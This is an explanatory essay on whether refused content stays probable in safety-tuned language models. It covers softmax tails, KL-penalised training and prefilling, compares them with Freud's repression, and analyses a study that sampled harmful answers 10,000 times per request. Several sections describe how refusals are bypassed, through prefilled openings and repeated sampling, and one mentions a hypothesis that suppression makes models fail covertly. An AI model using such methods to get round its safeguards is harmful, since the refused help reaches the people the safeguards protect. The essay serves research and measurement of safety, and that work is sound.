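# Whether Refused Content Stays Probable in Safety-Tuned Language Models, and What the Models Do When It Appears

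## Refusals as probabilities, and the two questions about what is refused

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Part of this further training teaches it to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. People in the field call the result a safety-tuned model.

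A refusal is one of many texts a model could produce. It is usually by far the most likely, but the text the model declined to write keeps some chance of appearing, even though the refusal looks like a yes-or-no decision from outside. "Suppressed content" means any text that developers have trained or told a model not to produce, such as a refused answer, a fact that later training should have removed, or a concept that an instruction rules out. We can ask how probable such content remains, and what the model writes next once some of it has appeared. The second question resembles Sigmund Freud's account of repression, in which an idea that the mind keeps out of consciousness comes back in altered form. The two questions are easy to confuse, but a model can do well on the first and badly on the second.

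### From scores to text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each step the network takes in its context (the prompt plus whatever it has written so far) and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that are all above zero and sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

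Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $t$ is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The temperature has no effect at $t = 1$, and lower values shift probability towards the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose a model has only three possible tokens at the start of a reply. "I", as in "I can't help with that", scores 5, "This" scores 2, and "First", which would open an actual answer, scores −3. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 0.05, so the probabilities are about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. Training can keep lowering the score of "First", and its probability will shrink, but it will never reach zero because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. (A computer may still round a small enough value to zero.) *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that, as a result, even tokens that make no sense as the next word must receive some probability.

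This guarantee is weak because every possible text, including gibberish, has a probability above zero. The size of the probability matters more than whether it is above zero. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) connects errors in very small probabilities to a limit on which distributions a network's last layer can express. A small probability on a token may therefore be an error in the model's estimate and not reflect anything it learned.

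A decoding method turns these probabilities into a choice of token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy model writes "I" every time and would never write an alternative, whether its probability was 0.03% or 40%. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "First" comes up about 3 times in 10,000. At temperature 0.5, it comes up about once in nine million.

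The softmax gives every token some probability, but operators can also remove unlikely tokens outright through the sampling rule. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that plain sampling from OpenAI's GPT-2 Large gave incoherent text. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, which holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together are sampled too often. Their remedy was top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those, and gives every other token a probability of zero. Top-k sampling does the same with a fixed number of tokens, k. In the toy case, a top-p setting of 0.95 leaves only "I", which passes the threshold alone, and a top-k setting of 2 also removes "First". A removed token is excluded only for that step, so the same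 content may still appear later, after a likelier opening.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the answer's tokens, and $t$ now counts positions. The product shrinks quickly as tokens are added. A hundred tokens at 90% each give a text with a probability of about 2.7 in 100,000, and the same arithmetic applies to one exact wording of a refusal. Finding the probability of the content in any wording therefore means adding up the probabilities of a great many texts. This total is the accessibility of suppressed content, defined as the probability that the content appears in the answer to a given prompt under stated sampling settings.

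Nobody can compute the sum directly, because the possible answers soon outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, as Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. In practice, researchers learn about the distribution by drawing samples, judging whether each contains the content, and counting those that do. Scholten and colleagues also warn that a model can show none of the content under greedy decoding and still produce it under sampling.

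### What training does to the odds

Developers teach refusal in stages. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), which announced a model family with public data and code, describes one current sequence, in which a base model goes through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as continued next-token training on pairs of a prompt and a good response. For some prompts, the good response is a refusal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe without reinforcement learning, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset, supplies about 11,000 of the examples and 2,200 of the pairs.

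Preference training uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's choices to fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a newer form, DPO, which fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

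RLHF normally charges a price for moving away from the earlier model. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the answers that the model $\pi$ produces. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The number $\beta$ sets how much this divergence counts against the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model also appears in DPO's loss function, so DPO makes the same trade-off.

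This objective has an exact best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β), and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that this distribution is optimal. For any candidate model $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only model that maximizes the objective.

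$Z$ cancels when two answers are compared, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward difference / β). Suppose that before this stage a model gives the refused answer with probability 0.2 and a refusal with probability 0.8, that the answer's reward is 10 lower than the refusal's, and that β is 1. The odds of the answer against the refusal start at 0.25. Multiplying by exp(−10), about 0.000045, reduces them to about 0.000011. The answer now appears in about 11 requests in a million, down from one in five. A tester who drew 10,000 samples would expect 0.11 appearances, and roughly nine in ten such tests would find none.

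The figure is very sensitive to β. With the same rewards, the answer appears in about 17 requests in 10,000 when β is 2, but only about one in two billion when β is 0.5. A reward gap of 10 is also large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for turning rewards into choices, raters would prefer the answer to the refusal about once in 22,000 comparisons. The arithmetic shows why a penalised model should still assign some probability to what it refuses, but estimating that probability for a particular product requires counting how often the refused content appears in its outputs.

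*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that maximising reward without the KL penalty puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers. The paper also describes a target that gives zero probability to one kind of text, such as anything containing a curse word, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged. A softmax model can come close to either target but cannot assign a probability of exactly zero.

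### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which real training runs don't reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that penalised training approaches this result only as it converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to stop a one-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training margin between preferred and rejected answers reached its goal, with accuracy near 100%, but the answers the model wrote freely did not change. The model is small and was trained on little data in these attempts, but the result shows that training metrics cannot replace sampling the model's answers.

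A training stage can also raise the rate of unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its published checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Supervised fine-tuning for the chat version lowered the rate to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and after reinforcement learning it was 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% after reinforcement learning. The stages differ in data as well as method, so these results don't show that DPO itself caused the rise.

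Some current training has no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, removed it when training models to reason at length on mathematical tasks, on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway and the restriction is unnecessary. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of the model's developers, Ai2's reinforcement-learning stage borrowed ideas from DAPO, so methods from mathematics do reach general assistants. Practice is divided, however. In the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which used rewards that arrive only at the end of a task, a common algorithm collapsed without the penalty. For a model trained without it, the formula above doesn't predict how much probability refused content keeps. The softmax still keeps that probability above zero, but we can't determine the amount from the objective.

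### One product, two questions

Every appearance of suppressed content has a beginning. Its probability therefore splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{content in full}) = P(\text{start}) \times P(\text{goes on} \mid \text{start})$$

The first factor is the chance that an answer starts toward the content. The second is the chance that an answer that has started continues to the end. If a model starts in 1 of 10,000 answers and continues to the end half the time, the full content appears in 1 of 20,000 answers, or 50 in a million.

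The probability that suppressed content appears in full is the probability that the model starts it multiplied by the probability that it then continues. What the model does when the content appears depends only on the second probability. The first model starts the content in 1 of 10,000 answers and then completes it half the time, while a second model starts it in half of its answers but completes it in only 1 of 10,000 of those cases. Both produce the full content once in 20,000 answers, so counting completed answers cannot distinguish them. But if someone supplies the opening words, the first model will finish the content half the time and the second almost never.

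The ideal solution also implies how suppression should divide between the factors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives its token-by-token form, in which the old probability of each next token is weighted according to the rewards of everything that could follow. Suppose the earlier answer's probability of 0.2 came from a 25% chance of starting the answer and an 80% chance of continuing once started. In the other 20% of starts, the model turned back by itself, which we assume earns the same reward as a plain refusal. After ideal training at β = 1, the model still starts the answer about 6% of the time, but its chance of continuing drops from 80% to about 1.8 in 10,000, so it almost always turns back. The product is 1.1 in 100,000, as before, and nearly all of the suppression is in the second factor.

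Real models tend to do the reverse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had changed the probabilities of Llama-2 and Gemma mostly at the first few tokens of an answer. One reason they give is that reward training scores answers the model itself produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful openings, so training rarely penalizes what would follow them. The second factor can therefore stay high because the first is low.

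### What can happen once the content is there

Suppressed content can enter a model's context in several ways. The model may sample it, as in the product above. Someone else may prefill it, which means writing it at the start of the model's turn. It may appear in the reasoning that many current models write before their answer. Or the prompt may name it, as any instruction to avoid a subject has to.

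Prefilling sets the first factor to one, so it measures the second directly. The network computes the same next-token probabilities for the same tokens in the same positions, whoever wrote them. But experimenters often supply words that the model would almost never have chosen, and results from such words may not hold for openings that the model produces on its own. The calculation is different when the content is in the reasoning or the prompt, because the answer has not yet begun and may not include the content at all.

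We distinguish four outcomes when refused content appears in a model's own turn. Suppose a model was trained not to give away the ending of a certain novel, but its turn already contains the first half of a sentence that does so. In continuation, the model completes the sentence. In a return, it breaks off and goes back to a refusal or to the answer it would normally have given. In disowning, it writes that the words are not its own. In management, it keeps dealing with the ending without stating it plainly. It might mention "what happens at the station", leave out the name that matters, deny one version of events, or qualify the sentence until little of it remains.

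A single answer can combine these outcomes. A model might disown the half-sentence and then decline, or decline and then hint. Studies that count outcomes need a rule for such cases, and two studies with different rules can report different rates for the same behaviour. Return and management are the hardest to separate, because a refusal that describes the refused content at length involves some of both.

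### Probable in the output, represented inside

The discussion so far concerns only the text a model outputs. Between its input and its output, a network also computes large arrays of numbers, called hidden states, which can carry information that never appears in the text. Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why developers would want that. A model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but it certainly should not assert it in half of its answers. Training that lowers the probability of a statement need not remove whatever the network uses to recognise it.

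A low output probability is therefore poor evidence that information has gone. Scholten and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted supposedly deleted information from hidden states. An occasional correct output also does not show that information remains. Suppose developers trained a model to forget a four-digit code, and the code now appears in 1 sample in 10,000. A model that had never seen the code and guessed evenly among all four-digit numbers would produce it at the same rate. To show that something remains, researchers have to compare the rate with that of a model that never had the information, or look inside the network with methods designed for this.

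## What the comparison with Freud predicts

A model that has stopped producing certain information may still carry it in its hidden states. Sigmund Freud similarly claimed that an idea can vanish from a person's conscious thought and still be present in the mind. He also held that keeping the idea out takes constant work, that it comes back in disguise, and that the person resists it when it does. We can turn each claim into a measurement on a language model, and some of the results could contradict him.

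### Freud's account

In "Repression" (1915), Freud wrote that the essence of repression lies in "turning something away, and keeping it at a distance, from the conscious". The mind typically turns away a wish that would cause anxiety if the person became aware of it. Bibliomania's *Repression*, a study guide, describes two stages. The mind first keeps an idea out of consciousness, then turns away its derivatives, the thoughts that grow out of it or become associated with it. The idea itself persists in the unconscious. Derivatives can reach consciousness if they are remote or distorted enough, but Freud found no general rule for how remote or distorted they must be.

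Freud held that repression takes continuous effort, not a single act with permanent results. The repressed idea keeps pushing towards consciousness, so the mind has to keep pushing back. A footnote in the essay compares the idea to an unwelcome guest who has been turned away but will break the door open unless the host keeps a permanent guard on it.

The *Introductory Lectures on Psychoanalysis* (1916–17) expand this picture by comparing the unconscious to a large entrance hall, full of jostling impulses, that opens onto a smaller drawing room where consciousness sits. A watchman on the threshold inspects each impulse and keeps out those he dislikes. Freud added that it makes little difference whether the watchman stops an impulse at the threshold or pushes it back out after it has entered. The same watchman appears as the patient's resistance when an analyst tries to lift a repression.

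Some repressed material reaches consciousness in altered form. *The Interpretation of Dreams* (Freud, 1900) had already described how a wish pressing towards consciousness meets a censorship and becomes distorted. *Freud Resources*, a set of reading notes that quotes the lectures at length, lists the main distortions in dreams. The dream may omit an element, replace it with an allusion, or shift the emphasis from something important to something trivial. Freud explained neurotic symptoms similarly, as substitutes for mental processes that the mind had interrupted.

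"Negation" (1925) adds a case in which the person says the repressed thing outright. A patient describing a dream says that the woman in it is not his mother, and Freud concludes that she is. An essay on "Negation" in the art journal e-flux stresses that the patient brought up his mother himself and could have left her out. The blog post *Excursus on Negation* (2016) quotes Freud's view that negation is already "a lifting of the repression" but not an acceptance of what is repressed. Even if the patient withdraws the "not" and agrees with the analyst, the repression continues.

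### Repression and deliberate suppression

In Freud's mature theory, people repress thoughts without knowing they are doing so, whereas in deliberate suppression a person knows the thought and decides not to voice it or dwell on it. Freud did not clearly separate the two in his early papers, and neither did his translators. The 1920 English version of his lectures, *General Introduction to Psychoanalysis*, titles the nineteenth lecture "Resistance and Suppression", while the later standard translation titles it "Resistance and Repression".

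Neither "repression" nor "suppression" fits a language model exactly. Developers choose what a model should refuse, but the model takes no part in that choice, since a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights. A prompt that tells a model to avoid a word is closer to deliberate suppression, as in Daniel Wegner's experiments with people who tried not to think of a white bear.

Part of Freud's theory also covers deliberate suppression. In the passages on slips of the tongue that *Freud Resources* quotes, a speaker decides not to say something, but the withheld intention comes out anyway by altering the permitted words, mingling with them or replacing them. So the prediction that suppressed content returns in another form does not depend on the content being unconscious. It can therefore be applied to language models even though there is no agreed way to tell whether anything in them is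 conscious.

### The mechanical account

A simpler account explains much of the same behavior without a guard or pressure. Because of the softmax, refused text always keeps some probability. Pretraining on a vast number of documents also taught the model to continue whatever text is in its context, and a document that has begun to explain something usually goes on explaining it. Safety training changed the probabilities in the situations it covered and left them largely unchanged elsewhere.

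On the mechanical account, a model continues refused content by default only if it wasn't trained on examples in which an answer starts with such content and then switches to a refusal. Training on these examples makes the switch a likely continuation too.

| Claim | Measurement | Freud's theory | Mechanical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content persists | How often it appears in samples, and whether researchers can decode it from hidden states | It persists | It persists |
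| Holding it back takes constant effort | Per-token KL divergence between the tuned model and the base model along a refused answer | Large at every position | Large only where training changed the odds, often at the opening |
| It returns in substitute form | Rates of related words, paraphrases and denials, against a control | Higher than ordinary association would give | No higher than association and rescaling would give |
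| Its surfacing meets resistance | Rate of return or disowning once the content is in context | High without special training | Low without special training |

### Persistence

Freud placed the persisting idea in the unconscious, not in the patient's speech, so decoding content from a model's hidden states tests his claim more directly than counting how often the model writes it. Researchers usually decode with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from those states. If a probe still found the suppressed content in a model that produced none of it in 10,000 samples, the result would be consistent with Freud's claim. The claim would be false for a model that, after unlearning a fact, neither produced it nor carried any more trace of it than a model that had never seen it.

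The mechanical account also predicts that refused content will persist, since a network needs some representation of a forbidden subject to recognise requests about it. Jean-Paul Sartre raised a related problem about people when he asked how a person could be unaware of what they censor, given that a censor has to know what it is censoring. The problem does not arise for a network, because it can respond to a pattern without any awareness.

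Evidence of persistence, however strong, therefore cannot favour Freud over the softmax. A finding that nothing persisted would count against both.

### Effort

A standard network does almost the same arithmetic to produce a token whether it is refusing or complying, so "effort" cannot mean extra computation. The nearest measurable equivalent is how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's at each position. Per-token KL divergence expresses this as a number:

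$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. Both models receive the same text, so $D_t$ measures how much training changed the next-token probabilities at that point.

Suppose that at each step a model can only go along with the refused answer or turn away from it. At the first token, the base model goes along half the time and the tuned model once in 1,000, which gives a divergence of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). By the twentieth token of the answer, the base model goes along 95% of the time. If the tuned model goes along 94% of the time, the divergence is about 0.001. If it goes along only 5% of the time, the divergence is about 2.65. The claim of constant effort is true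 only if the divergence stays high throughout the answer.

High values would still be ambiguous. Assistant training also changes tone, layout and length, so researchers need the same measurement on harmless answers as a baseline. The ideal solution for KL-penalised training also makes a model abandon answers it has started, and this requires no inner struggle. A low result is easier to interpret, because if the two models nearly agree once an answer is under way, nothing in the probabilities corresponds to a force that keeps holding the content back.

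That result would be less of a problem for Freud's image of the watchman than for his claim of constant effort. A guard who checks arrivals at the door resembles a model whose training changed mainly the first few tokens, the pattern that Qi and colleagues reported. The match is only partial, because a check of this kind works only at the start of an answer, while Freud's watchman also throws out impulses that have already entered, and the guard in the 1915 footnote never leaves his post.

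### Substitute forms

Related words can take the place of a suppressed word without any hidden pressure. For example, a model completing a sentence about the ending of a novel might give "station" a probability of 60% and "platform" 20%, with several unrelated words sharing the remaining 20%. If training lowers the score of "station" until its probability is almost zero and leaves the other scores unchanged, the softmax raises "platform" to about 50% and the unrelated words together to about 50%. A reader who sees "platform" in half of the answers might conclude that the suppressed word has returned in disguise.

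The ratio between the alternatives is more informative than the raw count. Rescaling keeps the ratio of "platform" to the unrelated words at one to one. Freud's displacement, in which an allusion replaces the original, would raise that ratio. Real training may well lower it, because a penalty on one word tends to spread to words that are represented similarly in the network. A larger rise in related words than rescaling explains would therefore be some evidence for Freud's claim.

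Prompts that name the forbidden word need a further control, because mentioning a word makes associated words more likely, whatever the instruction says about it. Researchers can compare such a prompt with one that mentions the word equally often without forbidding it.

Freud's remark about remote derivatives is harder to test. He said that distant associations to repressed material get through more easily than close ones, but a refusal learned from examples would also weaken as requests became less like those examples. Both accounts predict that hints will get through more often than plain statements. Freud also gave no rule for how remote an association must be, so almost any pattern of leakage could fit his theory after the fact.

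Freud drew his inference about denial from a patient who brought up his mother himself and then denied that he meant her. If a prompt tells a model not to discuss mothers and the model writes that its answer is not about mothers, the subject came from the prompt. Heimann and Hübener (2024) also argue, in *The extimate core of understanding*, that a model can write "There is no cat" only by following learned links between tokens, so that negation is "just another positive pattern in the data". If they are right, a model's denial may show only that such sentences are common in text of that kind. Their case is largely theoretical, with examples from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it does not settle how well newer models handle negation. Either way, a count of denials means little without the rate at which the same model denies things that nobody has suppressed.

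### Resistance

The two accounts differ most in what they predict will happen after the refused content has appeared. Freud's watchman should push it back out, while a next-token predictor with no relevant training should continue it. Researchers can test this by prefilling the opening of a refused answer, sampling what follows, and counting how often the model continues the answer, returns to refusing, or disowns the opening.

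Three things could make such a count misleading. First, developers may have trained the model to turn back, so a high rate of return would show that the training worked without supporting Freud. Second, the model may turn away from any text that looks out of place, so researchers should also try harmless openings that clash with the prompt. Third, a model that disowns words an experimenter prefilled is correct, whereas Freud's patient denied a thought that was his own. Disowning is closer to Freud's negation when the model sampled the words itself.

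A determined Freudian could interpret every outcome as support for the comparison. A model that continued the refused content would show the return of the repressed, one that turned back would show resistance, and a denial would be negation. The comparison is testable only if we decide beforehand which result would count against it. Freud had little interest in such tests. When the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig sent him reports of laboratory experiments on repression in 1934, Freud replied that psychoanalysis already rested on a wealth of reliable observations and did not depend on experimental verification, though he added that the experiments "can do no harm".

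### Published uses of the analogy

Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, calls safety alignment "an instance of normative repression". He notes that repression in Freud's account works unconsciously, while alignment works through explicit filtering, in which developers block some content and penalise some responses. He finds it paradoxical that this explicit filter has effects that neither users nor the model can identify.

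Of the three practices Boisnard counts as alignment, preference training fits the analogy best, because only it leaves the content in the network and makes it less likely to come out. If developers filter text out before training, the model has nothing to repress. A moderation system around the finished model can block text that the model itself generated freely.

He measured how systems tokenize a set of parallel sentences and found that Arabic needed between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many tokens as English, depending on the system. This is evidence of a bias built into the software, but it is not evidence about whether refused answers persist or meet resistance.

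Boisnard also answers an objection from Eric Anders, who had criticised earlier work on the same idea. Anders argues that an algorithm cannot have an unconscious because it is a formal procedure, and for the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan the unconscious always contains more meaning than any formal procedure can capture. Boisnard replies that he uses the word structurally, for whatever shapes a system's output, shows itself in symptoms, and cannot be examined by the system. This definition is so broad that it might include a rounding error in a spreadsheet. He concedes that the objection holds against an unconscious modelled on Freud's, a reservoir of repressed content. The predictions about persistence and resistance concern such a reservoir, so his defence does not cover them.

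Heimann and Hübener also draw on Lacan, but they compare language models with psychosis. In Lacan's theory, psychosis involves foreclosure, in which part of a person's system of language is missing and the person makes sense of things by working around the gap. They see the same structure when a model invents references. When asked for research on Ridolfo Capo Ferro, a fencing master about whom scholars have written little, ChatGPT cited a plausible paper that did not exist. Foreclosure is nearly the opposite of repression, because the content is absent rather than held back. The psychoanalytic writers therefore disagree about which of their concepts applies, and we can learn little from invented references about answers that a model could give but declines to.

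A post on an AI safety forum makes the much stronger claim that alignment training pushes unwanted behaviour into an artificial unconscious, from which it erupts under pressure, and that stronger suppression makes failures more covert and sophisticated. The post presents this as a hypothesis, supported only by informal sessions with Claude in which the writer judged the results. It leaves controlled experiments for later.

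The comparison with Freud predicts that refused content persists and that suppressing it backfires. The softmax already explains the persistence, but not the backfire. On the prompts used in training, reward training should have the opposite effect, because a larger penalty lowers the odds of the refused answer further. A fair test would be to train several copies of one model with different strengths of suppression and measure how often each fails covertly on prompts outside the training set. If backfire is real, the failure rate should rise with the strength of suppression.

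### Objections, and what the framing is good for

In Freud's theory, repression needs constant work because the person still wants something, and that drive keeps pushing the repressed wish towards consciousness. In this respect, safety training is more like a single event with lasting results, which Freud said repression was not. A language model's weights stay fixed while nobody is training it, and it computes nothing between runs. A refused answer that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 in January therefore has the same probability in June if the weights, prompt and settings are the same. No pressure builds up in between, and no further work is needed to keep the probability low.

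The analogy also lacks a patient whose past could be checked against an interpretation. *Freud Resources* quotes the case of a girl with an elaborate bedtime ritual who at first rejected Freud's interpretations with a decided "no", then gathered associations and memories of her own until she had accepted all of them. Critics can reasonably doubt that her agreement proved much, since Freud had proposed the interpretations, but someone might have checked them against her childhood. A model has no childhood, and its training data includes a great deal about Freud, so its agreement with a Freudian reading would be very weak evidence.

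Freud had to infer what a patient's mind had been like before a repression from what the patient said years later. With language models, researchers can examine a copy from before the suppression if developers publish the base model. Anyone can then give the base and tuned models the same text and compare their probabilities token by token. Researchers can also train a second model on data that excludes the information.

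The best argument for the framing is that it suggests measurements that the mechanical account alone might not. A tester who thinks only of leftover probability will count completed answers. A response that alludes to "what happens at the station", or denies one particular ending without being asked, contains no completed answer and so scores zero. Freud's theory gives a reason to score the allusion and the denial separately, even if both turn out to be ordinary word association.

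## How often a refused answer still appears in 10,000 samples

Counting completed harmful answers is the most direct way to estimate how probable refused content remains, though it misses hints and denials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by sending the same requests to the same models thousands of times.

The researchers took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, and added no wording designed to get around a refusal. They tested five small, open, safety-tuned models from 2024 and 2025. For each request, they drew 10,000 answers from each model at temperature 1.0, plus one by greedy decoding. That produced more than 3 million answers per model, so they used another language model as a judge. It gave each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, according to how much the answer would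 help someone carry out the request. Answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. Vague or incomplete help can score 0.25 or 0.5, which counted as harmless.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
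| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The table gives percentages of requests, not answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 5 of the 313 requests and at least one harmful sampled answer to about 230. A request counts the same in the last column whether 1 or 5,000 of its answers were harmful, so the table doesn't show how accessible any particular answer is.

In a smaller test in the same paper, with 100 samples for each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests, Qwen2.5-7B to 17% and Phi-4 to 5%. Most of Llama's rise to 74% must therefore come from requests where a harmful answer has a probability between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

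The two tests also rank the models differently, so which model is safer depends on how often people will ask. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding, Llama looks safer at 100 samples, and Qwen looks safer at 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the order changes after 1,000 samples per request. Qwen seems to give refused answers to fewer requests than Llama does, but with a higher probability on each.

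### What zero harmful answers show

Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to about 82% of the requests in 10,000 attempts each. The probability for those requests could still be well above zero. If a harmful answer has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest $p$ that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

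$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. This is the zero-count case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, a formula from 1934 that Scholten and colleagues use to calculate an upper limit on how often a model might leak information. The bound also works when some samples contain the content, and it requires no assumptions about how the model distributes probability over texts.

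For 10,000 clean samples, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A service that received the same request a million times a day could produce 300 harmful answers daily and still have a reasonable chance of passing this test. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean samples per request. Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per request in their safety tests, so their bound could not fall below about 3 in 1,000.

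One harmful answer in 10,000 isn't very informative either. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 1,800.

### Could the judge explain the result?

Even a judge that wrongly flagged only 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for about 63% of requests if it checked 10,000 answers to each, since $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$. This is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues list as a limitation that the judge can make mistakes, but they report no human check of the flagged answers.

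If every request flagged for Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be about 2 in 100,000 answers, and the same rate would flag only 17.9% of requests for any other model. False alarms can therefore explain Llama's 74% only if the judge misclassifies Llama's answers much more often than Olmo's. It might, because a refusal that discusses the subject at length is easier to mistake for help than a short one.

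The 100-sample test is better evidence because an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag only about 1% of requests, well below the 5%, 11% and 17% that the three models reached. Refused answers therefore seem to reappear under plain repeated sampling, but the percentages at 10,000 samples could be substantially inflated.

Automatic judges can agree on nearly all answers and still disagree about which ones are harmful. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared two other automatic judges, one based on the StrongREJECT rubric, on answers from a Qwen model. They agreed on 98.8% of answers, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.387 out of a possible 1. Harmful answers were so rare that nearly all the agreement came from answers both judges passed. If the judges flagged equally often, these figures imply that only about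 a quarter of the answers flagged by either judge were flagged by both.

Judges may also lean towards false alarms. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, annotators labelled 500 answers without seeing the verdicts of a language-model judge. Compared with their labels, the judge had 43 false alarms and 3 misses. The paper attributes the false alarms to the judge reacting to an answer's topic instead of its content. The sample deliberately included attacks and several test conditions, so 43 in 500 isn't an error rate for ordinary refusals. A lean towards false alarms still matters here, because a single one is enough to move a request into the last column of the table.

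Two easy checks would settle much of this. People could read the flagged answers for requests that had only one or two, and researchers could report how many requests had at least five. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce five or more flagged answers for only about 0.4% of requests.

### How other sampling settings would change the figures

Angell and colleagues report a temperature of 1.0 but no top-p or top-k setting for the tested models. If they sampled from the full distribution, a product that truncates it would give different results. The size of the difference would depend on how the model reaches the harmful answer.

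Two hypothetical answers each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The first needs one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and everything after it is certain. The second needs four tokens with a probability of 1 in 10 each, and the only alternative at each step has a probability of 90%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 eliminates the first answer because the most likely alternative to its unlikely token exceeds the threshold by itself. It doesn't change the second answer's probability, because 90% is below the threshold, so the rule keeps both tokens at every step.

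Both answers are less likely at a lower temperature. Halving the temperature squares the odds at each step, so the probability of the first answer drops to about 1 in 100 million and that of the second to about 1 in 45 million. Scholten and colleagues also found less leakage at lower temperatures in their unlearning experiments.

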